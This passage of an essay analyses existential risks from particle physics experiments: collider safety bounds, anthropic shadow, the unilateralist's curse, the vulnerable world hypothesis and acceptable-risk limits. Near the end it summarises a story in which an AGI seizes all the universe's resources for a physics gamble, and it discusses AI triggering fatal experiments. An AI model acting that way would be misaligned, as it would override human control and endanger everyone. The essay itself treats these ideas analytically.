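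The case for safety then depended on black holes evaporating, which Ord and colleagues found that papers on black holes at colliders took for granted. In 2001, however, two physicists proposed using colliders to test whether black holes evaporate, and critics began to question whether evaporation could be assumed. William Unruh, a leading expert on black holes, also said that the radiation that would make them evaporate might not exist, though he added that physics "would really, really have to be weird" for that to be true (quoted in Nautilus' *Outsmarting the CERNageddon*). By 2008 Giddings and Mangano had added evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars that does not depend on evaporation.

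Johnson calls this "a repeating pattern of retreat and refortification" and complains that physicists presented each new argument with the same certainty as the last. MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) also calls it worrying that CERN's assurances changed several times in about ten years. Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that conventional risk assessment works poorly for leading-edge experiments and that courts should use qualitative reasoning instead. A judge who cannot check the physics could still ask how long earlier assurances lasted.

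The history is good evidence that the physicists were overconfident in 1999, but weaker evidence of danger. The 2008 argument covers possibilities that the original one left out, and people naturally change their arguments in response to criticism. The failure of the 1999 assurance did not make disaster likely, because disaster would still have required several other improbable conditions.

### How much danger a flaw would add

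The total depends heavily on the chance of disaster if an argument fails. The table keeps the report's original claim of one in a billion and changes the other two numbers.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
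| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason to think an experiment safe, but it does not make the experiment dangerous. Most errors are also harmless. When Kent corrected the claim that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, the underlying physical bound stayed the same. Rates of retraction and dosing errors include every kind of mistake, many of which would not change a conclusion, so anyone who uses them to estimate P(not A) should use a correspondingly low figure for P(X|not A). Combining the high error rate for all mistakes with the high danger that would follow only from the worst ones would be double counting.

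Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest quantity to estimate. For the LHC, they work backwards from an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume a chance that low without a substantive argument, and concluded in 2008 that the safety report should not be the final word.

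Many physicists would find 0.15% absurdly high for a disaster that needs several unlikely things to be true at once. They may well be right, but they need reasons that don't depend on the argument assumed to have failed.

**Independent arguments** can supply those reasons. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for making separate arguments from evaporation, electric charge and the survival of dense stars.

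The multiplication works only if the arguments do not share a weakness. If there is a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake that would defeat both arguments, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than before. Evaporation and the loss of charge involve closely related quantum processes, so those two arguments might well fail together. The evidence from stars has different premises, so it probably adds more assurance.

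Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that methods be tested against smaller and more common accidents where possible. They adopt Calogero's suggestion that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate a danger, with the two criticising each other's work over several rounds. Calogero complained that many of his colleagues seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. People who want a particular answer tend to stop looking for errors once they reach that answer, and this applies to protesters as well as laboratories.

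Even without such bias, people may not have a consistent estimate of the risk. In 2008 Yudkowsky noticed that he would much rather let the LHC run than press a button with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world, which suggests he put the LHC's risk below one in a million. But he did not think he could make a million statements as secure as "the LHC will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which suggests a risk of at least one in a million. He was unsure which judgment to give up.

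This counts against any confident figure for P(X|not A), high or low. Very small probabilities can still be reliable in some cases. Ord and colleagues cite another point of Yudkowsky's, that running a lottery requires correctly calculating probabilities below one in a million. But lottery organisers design the mechanism themselves and can watch it work many times, whereas no one has ever observed a collider catastrophe.

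Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with the end of the world, so keeping hold of it is just as likely to cause the disaster as dropping it. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is:

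0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

That is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### How little a clean record excludes

An experimenter who distrusts calculations might rely on experience instead. If each trial has an independent chance *p* of disaster, the probability of *n* harmless trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

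Statisticians call this the rule of three, because e⁻³ is about 5%. (It produces the same factor of three that weakened the bound from the Moon's survival.)

| Harmless trials | Risk per trial that the record cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Someone with good theoretical reasons to expect no danger can reasonably believe that the true risk is far lower, but the record of past survival alone gives surprisingly little support for that belief. A collider with a 90% chance of destroying the world in any ten-year period would still have a 10% chance of getting through its first ten years. Surviving the first decade therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a 90% chance of disaster in the second.

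The rule also assumes that a disaster would be obvious by now. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, reports that physicists at Brookhaven defended further work at RHIC by saying that past collisions had caused "no issue". He replies that a dangerous strangelet could remain inside the Earth for years before anyone noticed it, so the most recent years without a visible disaster may be only weak evidence of safety.

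Past trials are also evidence about later ones only if the two are alike. RHIC was supposed to collide gold nuclei for ten years. By 2016 it was in its fifteenth year, had also collided copper and uranium, and could produce many times more collisions than its original design allowed. Johnson says that Brookhaven had made no new safety assessment in that time. Applying the long record of gold collisions to the first uranium collisions required an argument that the two were alike, and that argument could be wrong. The difficulty is greater for an experiment meant to create conditions that nobody has created before.

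Natural collisions provide much longer records. The Brookhaven reviewers counted 10⁴⁷ heavy-ion collisions, which would rule out a risk above about 3 in 10⁴⁷ per collision if natural collisions are comparable to those in the collider and survivors can treat their own survival as ordinary evidence.

### Tegmark and Bostrom's bound

Survivors will always find a record of survival, whether disasters on their planet are almost impossible or the planet has been extraordinarily lucky. This bias, which arises because only survivors can examine the record, is called an observation selection effect. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates it with a huge volcanic eruption. An eruption large enough to have prevented people from existing could happen in the future, but people cannot expect to find traces of one in their past.

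Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that Earth's past survival is less reassuring than it seems. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would live in a region that it had missed. They therefore looked for evidence that could have turned out differently for observers who survived.

For strangelets and black holes, the evidence comes from other planets and stars, whose destruction need not have harmed anyone on Earth. No planet in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole or a ball of strange matter. Some planets around other stars block part of their star's light as they pass in front of it, so they have not collapsed either. Many stars have survived for more than ten billion years. This evidence would be misleading only if the destruction of one body tended to spread to others, including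 the Earth.

The risk of vacuum decay is harder to bound, because nobody could see a bubble before it arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore use the date the Earth formed. If decay were common, few regions of space would last long enough to form planets late, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is evidence against frequent decay.

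Let *f*(*t*) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time *t*, and let τ be the average time before decay reaches a given region. The share of observers whose planets formed at time *t* is then proportional to:

*f*(*t*) × e^(−*t*/τ)

If τ were one billion years, a region would be only about 1.7% as likely to last 9.1 billion years as to last 5 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom assume that the time intelligent life takes to evolve adds the same danger for early and late planets, so it cancels out of the calculation.

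Using an existing estimate of when habitable planets formed, they exclude values of τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, below 1.6 billion at 99% and below 1.1 billion at 99.9%. They round the last figure to get their headline bound of at most one catastrophe per billion years. They assume a constant rate and rely on a model of planet formation, but expect better calculations to change the bound only modestly. The bound would be tighter if they allowed for the growing volume of space from which a bubble could have reached us.

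The bound covers events that permanently sterilise a planet and whose rate doesn't depend on human activity, so it excludes nuclear war and engineered diseases. It covers colliders indirectly, because natural collisions resemble the artificial ones. Tegmark and Bostrom use the Brookhaven review's figure that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing the one-in-a-billion bound by 1,000 gives an annual risk from accelerators of at most 10⁻¹².

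Kent found a mistake in the original version of the argument. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent, 2005), he explains that late formation is informative only if the catastrophe could also have prevented the planet from forming. Vacuum decay could have done that, but a strangelet that arrived before the solar system existed would probably have drifted away, and an asteroid can only hit a planet that already exists. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes, and use late formation only for vacuum decay.

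Kent's other objection affects the figure for accelerators. On the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, natural disasters would be only ten times as common as artificial ones. The bound would then be 10⁻¹⁰ a year, even if the rest of the argument were correct. The Brookhaven reviewers thought these assumptions unlikely, but Kent says that neither they nor Tegmark and Bostrom give a good argument that the probability of those assumptions is small compared with 10⁻¹².

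### Whether survivors underestimate the risk

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extend the worry to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They argue that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the dangers that could have killed all observers. They call the histories that nobody could have lived to observe the "anthropic shadow".

In one of their examples, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. In histories without a fatal catastrophe, survivors should expect to find one in this fraction of past periods:

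(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

The true chance is 5.5 times higher than that, so survivors who relied on the record would seem to be badly misled.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation starts from a known chance of 50% and works out what survivors would see, whereas real survivors have to infer the chance from what they have seen. If catastrophes were that common and that deadly, a long history would be extremely improbable, so its length is strong evidence that they are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, and that a long record is as reliable a guide to the risk as a long series of coin tosses is to a coin's bias.

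He illustrates this with Jack, who lives on Earth late in its history, and Jill, who lives safely on Mars and studies the Earth. Jill could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, but she finds that they have survived for a very long time and concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same history, and knowing that he is Jack gives him no further evidence about volcanoes. He should therefore reach the same conclusion, even though he could never have discovered that everyone on Earth had died. Toby Crisford had already argued in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) that simply using past frequencies was probably all right.

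A commenter called Trammell gives a smaller example in the discussion under Rose's forum post about Thomas's paper (2024). Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, and the world gets through its first year. The probability that the risk is 50% should then fall:

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 36%

Two competing theories of how to reason about one's place among all observers both give this answer. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, shows that they can disagree when there are several planets. In his two-planet example, one theory gives about 36% and the other 38.5%, but survival is still evidence of a lower risk under both. To ignore survival completely, people would have to compare themselves only with others living at the same stage of history, and Trammell knows of nobody who has defended that rule. Thomas's conclusion depends on a contested view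 about how to reason from known chances, but the alternatives discussed there would restore only a small part of the effect.

The same reasoning applies to a puzzle Yudkowsky posed about the LHC. He imagined the machine failing repeatedly for ordinary reasons, with a 50% chance of failure each time. If a working LHC would destroy the world, survivors would see only failures, so a long run of them might look like a warning. He suspected that after 20 in a row he would want to bet on another. But 20 such failures have a probability of about one in a million whether the machine is dangerous or harmless. Seeing them should therefore not change anyone's estimate of the danger, although it might suggest that the engineers had misjudged the 50%.

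Thomas also recalculates the bound on vacuum decay, using the fact that no bubble has reached us in 13.7 billion years, which Tegmark and Bostrom deliberately left out. His method gives a lower bound on τ of about 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence. The other figures in the right-hand column come from the same formula.

| Confidence | Minimum τ from the Earth's late formation | Minimum τ from survival |
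|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

The methods' results differ by less than a factor of two, which hardly matters given the huge number of natural collisions. The disagreement is more important as evidence of how easily arguments fail. Ord and colleagues treat the neglect of observation selection as a demonstrated flaw in the safety case for RHIC, one that went unnoticed for the machine's first five years. If Thomas is right, the original reviewers did not make that mistake and the correction was wrong.

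## What changes when many agents can experiment

The risk figures for RHIC and the LHC each cover one machine run by one laboratory. If many experimenters could create dangerous new conditions, the small risks from even very safe experiments might add up to a large one. The decision to run a doubtful experiment could also fall to whoever was most confident about it.

### How small risks add up

If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of causing disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* attempts is:

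1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p*, the chance that an attempt causes disaster, is one in a million. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 0.1% over 1,000 attempts and about 63% over 1,000,000. With eight billion people alive, 1,000 attempts mean about 8 million expected deaths. For the total risk of a million attempts to be no more than one in a million, the risk per attempt would have to be no more than about one in a trillion.

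The total risk is the same whether one laboratory makes every attempt or a thousand share them, but in the second case each laboratory can truthfully report that its own contribution is tiny.

The formula assumes the attempts are independent, but much of the uncertainty in physics is about facts common to all of them. Nobody may know whether a certain device can trigger vacuum decay, but the answer is the same for everyone who builds one. In each row of the table, the first attempt has a one in a million chance of disaster.

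| Source of the risk | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A separate one in a million chance each time | 0.1% | 63% |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance that disaster is possible and, if so, a 1 in 1,000 chance each time | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| A one in a million chance that disaster is possible and, if so, certainty on the first attempt | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

In the last row, one harmless run shows that the experiment is safe, so repeating it adds no further risk. Trying new experiments is therefore more dangerous than repeating old ones. A thousand laboratories running the same collision share one uncertainty about the theory, but if each tried something new, there would be up to a thousand separate chances of discovering that a theory was wrong.

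### The unilateralist's curse

When several agents can run the same experiment, it happens if any one of them goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms, so the Earth cools anyway. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse: when each agent can act alone, the group takes harmful actions too often, even if every member wants what is best for everyone.

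In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action, and random errors make the estimate too high as often as too low. If the true value is negative and each agent has a probability *p* of judging it to be positive, the chance that at least one of *N* agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This is the same formula as before, but *p* is now the chance of a misjudgment.

Suppose an experiment's true value is −1, measured in standard deviations of the agents' errors. A single agent would wrongly approve it about 16% of the time.

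| Agents able to act alone | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The average of twenty estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest one. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins and pays too much.

In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did so, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Then staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear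 secrecy was doing more harm than publication would. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

The percentages in the table assume that the agents' errors are independent. Physicists who learned the same theory and read the same safety report will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, twenty laboratories would wrongly approve the experiment 16% of the time, the same rate as one laboratory. The curse would disappear, but a laboratory would also learn nothing by asking the other nineteen for their opinions.

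### Restraining the most optimistic agent

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone for the common good should lower their willingness to do so by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe several ways to put the principle into practice.

The agents can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning. This may not be enough, because well-informed people often still disagree, and sometimes the information is dangerous to share.

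An agent can also correct for the curse on its own, by asking how good the experiment would look if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, actions are as likely to be good as bad, and the best rule for four agents is for each to go ahead only if it estimates the value at more than 1, rather than more than 0. In the example above, this would reduce the chance of a wrong decision from 50% to about 9%. The agents wouldn't need to communicate, but they would need a rough idea of how many others could act. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* emphasises that the curse does not apply to all agents.

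The simplest remedy is for agents to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. Even letting the tallest agent decide would remove the bias toward action, though Bostrom and his co-authors prefer existing laws or a majority vote. If five agents voted on the experiment in the example, a majority would wrongly approve it about 3% of the time, compared with 58% if each could act alone. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources). They resumed it after agreeing on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

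The result of a vote on a dangerous physics experiment could depend on who was allowed to vote. People who thought the experiment unwise may never have built the equipment, so a vote among those able to run it would favour going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone affected, which in this case would mean everyone alive, but leave the question open. They also warn that giving every agent a veto would cause the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic agent would decide for the group, which would then give up experiments worth running.

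Bostrom and his co-authors raise the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of the others with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier generations may have been too obedient, in which case the curse partly corrected another bias.

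The historical objection is fairly strong for leaks and inventions, because societies survived the failures and kept the benefits of the successes. It is much weaker for an experiment that could kill everyone, since one failure would outweigh all the successes.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial discoveries), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can draw balls but cannot put them back.

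His hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve the most serious global problems together.
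- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. This is a lower threshold than for an existential risk. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

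His main example is "easy nukes", a scenario in which physicists in the 1930s discover how to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. With so many people able to destroy a city, a few of them would do it. A more destructive technology could threaten civilisation even if it were harder to use. Vacuum decay is the extreme case, because a single success anywhere could destroy civilisation.

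Energy requirements may offer little protection. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) estimates that electricity with the same energy as a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining the nuclear material. Strumia's proposed electron beams would also need surprisingly little energy, but they would require an accelerator far beyond anything people can build. These obstacles could shrink as technology improves.

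### An experiment that is unexpectedly fatal

Bostrom also considers black balls that require no ill will. In a scenario he calls "surprising strangelets", a particle physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter. He stipulates that the experimenters would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated well with everyone else, because they believed the benefits outweighed the risks. He says the chance of such a disaster is completely negligible according to existing analysis. If it did happen, he thinks a hidden flaw in the analysis would be a far more likely explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

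Bostrom contrasts this with "Castle Bravissimo", named after Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb test whose designers overlooked the reaction of lithium-7. In this alternative history, an atomic bomb can ignite the atmosphere, and the Los Alamos physicists overlook the danger just as easily. In a second version, they know of a 1% risk and could settle the question with ten more years of study. They would want to wait but fear that Hitler might not. They might still have decided to test the bomb, even though a 1% risk would have meant about 23 million expected deaths.

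That version is partly a failure of coordination, because an enforceable agreement between the warring countries could have prevented the disaster. In the strangelet scenario, everyone could cooperate perfectly and still make the same mistake. This limits what Bostrom's remedies could do about dangerous physics experiments.

### Surveillance as a remedy

Halting all technological progress would be unrealistic and, Bostrom thinks, a catastrophe in its own right. He suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because one such person would be enough to cause it with some technologies. More caution could help prevent accidents, but only if less cautious people did not get the same technology later.

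He concludes that protection against most kinds of black ball would require global governance and extremely effective preventive policing. To show what such policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person a year, watching eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion annually.

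Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help dictators suppress rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow an alternative. He doesn't judge whether the benefits would justify these dangers, but he argues that governments might have to build the system in advance, because they might have only days or hours to respond to a dangerous discovery.

The forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* tentatively opposes worldwide real-time surveillance because it could make totalitarian rule more likely and perhaps permanent. Another post, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, portrays Bostrom's plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A commenter called this unfair because Bostrom discusses the drawbacks himself.

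Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule radicalises many of those who come to want destruction. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a young scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death. Years later, she receives a message from another planet telling humanity to stay silent, and she replies with an invitation to invade. Her story is an extreme case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one embittered person decides for everyone, but it assumes that there are invaders within reach and is not evidence of how often repression has this effect on real people.

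Surveillance could stop people from doing something the authorities already considered dangerous. Its main weakness, for experiments like the one in "surprising strangelets", is that it would not stop an experiment the authorities had approved by mistake. A world government might reduce the number of experiments, but it could also replace many separate safety reviews with a single one that everyone relied on.

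Ćirković proposes looking for black balls before anyone draws them. Researchers would map possible technologies and how each depends on others, then identify the dangerous branches. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without knowing every part in detail, because he understands how the main groups of parts work together. In Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, "tech locks" use a complete map of this kind to keep each community at its chosen level of technology. Such a map is a premise of the novel, but the most dangerous experiments are those whose results nobody can yet predict.

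Even an incomplete map could help experimenters avoid known dangers, but it could also help people find them. Nielsen compares dangerous technologies to demons in folk stories that appear when someone speaks their true name, because knowing that something is possible can be most of what a capable person needs to build it. He also asks whether people could design surveillance that reliably detects catastrophic threats while protecting liberty at least as well as current arrangements do. He thinks the idea deserves serious work but does not offer a design.

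### A friendly world

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life but now doubts it, and he complains that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious. He also describes a range of possibilities between the two hypotheses, such as a world where a fatal technology might exist but always be too difficult for more than a few states to use.

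Deliberate experiments could produce dangers that chance has not. This limits one argument for a friendly world, which is that anything dangerous and easy to produce would already have arisen by chance. On this argument, if water could easily turn into ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches, it would probably have done so at some point in the Earth's history. Nielsen replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion would explore only a minute fraction of them. Someone who understood water could search for the dangerous arrangement directly. The cosmic-ray argument has the same limitation, because an advanced civilisation could arrange collisions that would almost never happen by chance.

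Nielsen illustrates an unsuspected danger with an imaginary planet whose atmosphere is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium grains with a thin, inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then a chemist makes a little oxygen and a strong spark. The magnesium burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, which supplies more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the sand. A planet-wide fire would have seemed absurd until someone understood the chemistry, after which anyone could have started one.

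Nielsen made only a few basic checks of the chemistry. Lightning and meteorites would also provide heat and sparks on such a planet, so the example works only if they could not ignite the sand without extra oxygen. Otherwise, the planet would probably have burned long before anyone evolved to study it.

Neither hypothesis is testable in the usual way, because both concern every technology people might ever invent. A cheap device that killed everyone would refute the friendly hypothesis, but nobody would be left to record the result. The record of physics so far is mixed. Air turned out to be extremely hard to ignite, but nuclear weapons work, even though US Admiral William Leahy, who had long experience with explosives, had insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

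### Stories in which physics is more dangerous

A character in Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* asks what would have happened if the ancient Greeks could have made the equivalent of nuclear weapons from materials lying around. Another character answers that history "would have been shorter". The first asks how anyone can know that our physics is safer. A physicist who discovered an easy way to cause enormous destruction might not tell anyone, so the world would look the same to everyone else.

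The story assumes that nearly all the discoverers would keep the secret, which becomes less plausible as their number grows. If each has an independent 10% chance of revealing it, the chance that all stay silent is 12% for 20 discoverers and 0.5% for 50. Public silence is therefore good evidence against a weapon that many physicists would have noticed by now, but weak evidence against one that only a few could have discovered recently.

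In Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a young wizard investigates the rules of magic by experiment, and an unbreakable magical vow later binds him not to destroy the world. We know of no physical way to make a promise unbreakable. Scientists who agree to a moratorium can later leave it, and newcomers may never join. Even an unbreakable vow might not prevent an accident, because someone who believed an experiment was safe would not realise that it broke the vow.

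The short story *An AGI's Repugnant Physics Experiment* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities, that notices a slim chance of expanding far beyond the known universe. The possible gain is so large that the AGI uses all the universe's available resources to improve its understanding of physics. The story assumes that the AGI values a billion universes about a billion times as much as one. If each additional universe mattered less to it than the one before, the gamble would be much less attractive. The story also assumes that physics allows such an expansion, and nobody knows whether it does.

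### AI systems as experimenters

The forum discussion *What qualities does an AGI need to have to realize the risk* considers whether an AI could trigger vacuum decay by mistake. The questioner imagines two theories that agree about everything observed in nature but differ about conditions that only an experimenter could create. An AI that prefers simpler theories might choose the one without a false vacuum and run a fatal experiment. One reply says an AI is unlikely to know enough to run the experiment without also knowing about the danger, and another asks why an AI would differ from a human physicist. A preference for simplicity may encourage caution in this case, because the Standard Model predicts a false vacuum unless physicists add something to it. An AI can also prefer a simple theory without being certain of it. The danger comes from ignoring the chance that the preferred theory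 is wrong, which human experimenters can also do.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) is more concerned about how many agents could make dangerous discoveries. He argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, could quickly find cheap and deadly technologies that people might have taken centuries to discover or never discovered. Building an AI that refuses to help would not solve this, because other people could build one that doesn't refuse, and the understanding that makes an AI useful also makes it dangerous. He also argues that progress might be too sudden for institutions to adapt. His main examples are engineered diseases and other weapons, which may need far less equipment than a collider. A million copies of an AI would still need an accelerator to run Strumia's experiment, though they might find a cheaper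 way to build one. The copies would also probably share many errors, so their agreement that an experiment was safe would be much weaker evidence than agreement among a million independent physicists.

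## How small a risk would be small enough, and who decides

Someone has to decide how small a risk is small enough, whether one laboratory chooses or a group votes. Brookhaven started RHIC without any agreed limit on the risk of destroying the Earth. In 2003 Kent tried to work out what that limit would be if it matched how societies treat smaller dangers.

### From a bound to a number of deaths

Kent starts from the number of expected deaths that the risk bounds for RHIC allow in a world of six billion people. The main supernova bound, a 2 in 100 million chance of catastrophe over ten years, allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest lunar bound allows up to 60,000.

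For one person, a risk of 2 in 100 million is about the same as a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in any given year. To show why the expected deaths still matter, he uses two assumptions from standard risk analysis:

- Each extra death is at least as bad as the one before, so killing a million people is at least a million times as bad as killing one.
- A gamble is at least as bad as its average outcome. People act on this when they buy insurance, which costs them more on average than it pays out.

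Together, these mean that a risk at the bound, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone, is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than six billion separate deaths should consider the risk worse than that.

If a lottery picked the 120 people to be sacrificed from the whole world, each person would face the same 2 in 100 million chance of dying as from the collider, so the collider would not share the risk more fairly. Someone who still prefers the collider has to believe that it is better for the deaths to come all at once or not at all.

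Kent then asks how many certain deaths would be acceptable in order to run RHIC. He guesses that most people would say fewer than about ten, and he thinks it clear that politicians would not have authorised a machine that was certain to kill 120. For the risk to be negligible, expected deaths would have to be well below one, which means a probability of catastrophe well below 1.6 in ten billion. Only the tightest lunar bound, 2 in 100 billion, is below that figure, and it still allows about one-eighth of an expected death.

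### What British radiation policy would imply

Kent also compares the bounds with a policy that already existed. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board set limits for places that store solid nuclear waste. Operators had to keep the risk of serious harm to health below one in 100,000 a year and continue reducing it until it fell below one in a million. The limits applied to the people most at risk, and a typical accident would kill fewer than ten. He summarises the policy as forbidding a risk of more than one in a million a year of killing about five people, and scales it up:

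0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005 expected deaths a year

0.000005 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

Because of risk aversion, he argues that the acceptable risk of killing everyone should be far below even 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

His last step counts future generations. He supposes that about ten billion people, each living 100 years, could occupy the Earth for another billion years:

10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁷ lives

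In his round figures, that is ten million times the number of people alive now, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. The table converts each limit to cover RHIC's planned ten years and compares it with the supernova bound.

| Standard | Limit for ten years | How far the bound exceeds it | Main premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one expected death | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 120 times | Killing everyone is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths |
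| Radiation policy | 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 million times | The policy limits expected deaths |
| Radiation policy, with future lives | 10⁻²¹ | 20 trillion times | A life that never begins counts as much as one cut short |

The premise about radiation policy is open to doubt. The British limits may be meant to restrict the risk to each exposed person, however many people are exposed. A collider would then face the same limit of one in a million a year, because each person's risk of dying would equal the risk of catastrophe. The supernova bound, about 2 in a billion a year, would be well below that limit, and the weakest lunar bound would be right at it. But under a purely individual limit, a one in a million chance of killing everyone would be as acceptable as the same chance of killing five people. Regulators who use individual limits probably assume that only a small group is exposed.

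The premise about future lives is more controversial. Kent points out that the British guidelines give people living at any future time at least as much protection as people alive now. This only partly supports him, because the guidelines protect people who will exist, while extinction would prevent people from existing. He concedes that it is hard to say who would bear that loss. As a test, he asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone on a planet that remained habitable. Someone who answers no has little reason to accept the limit of 10⁻²².

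### Objections to such strict limits

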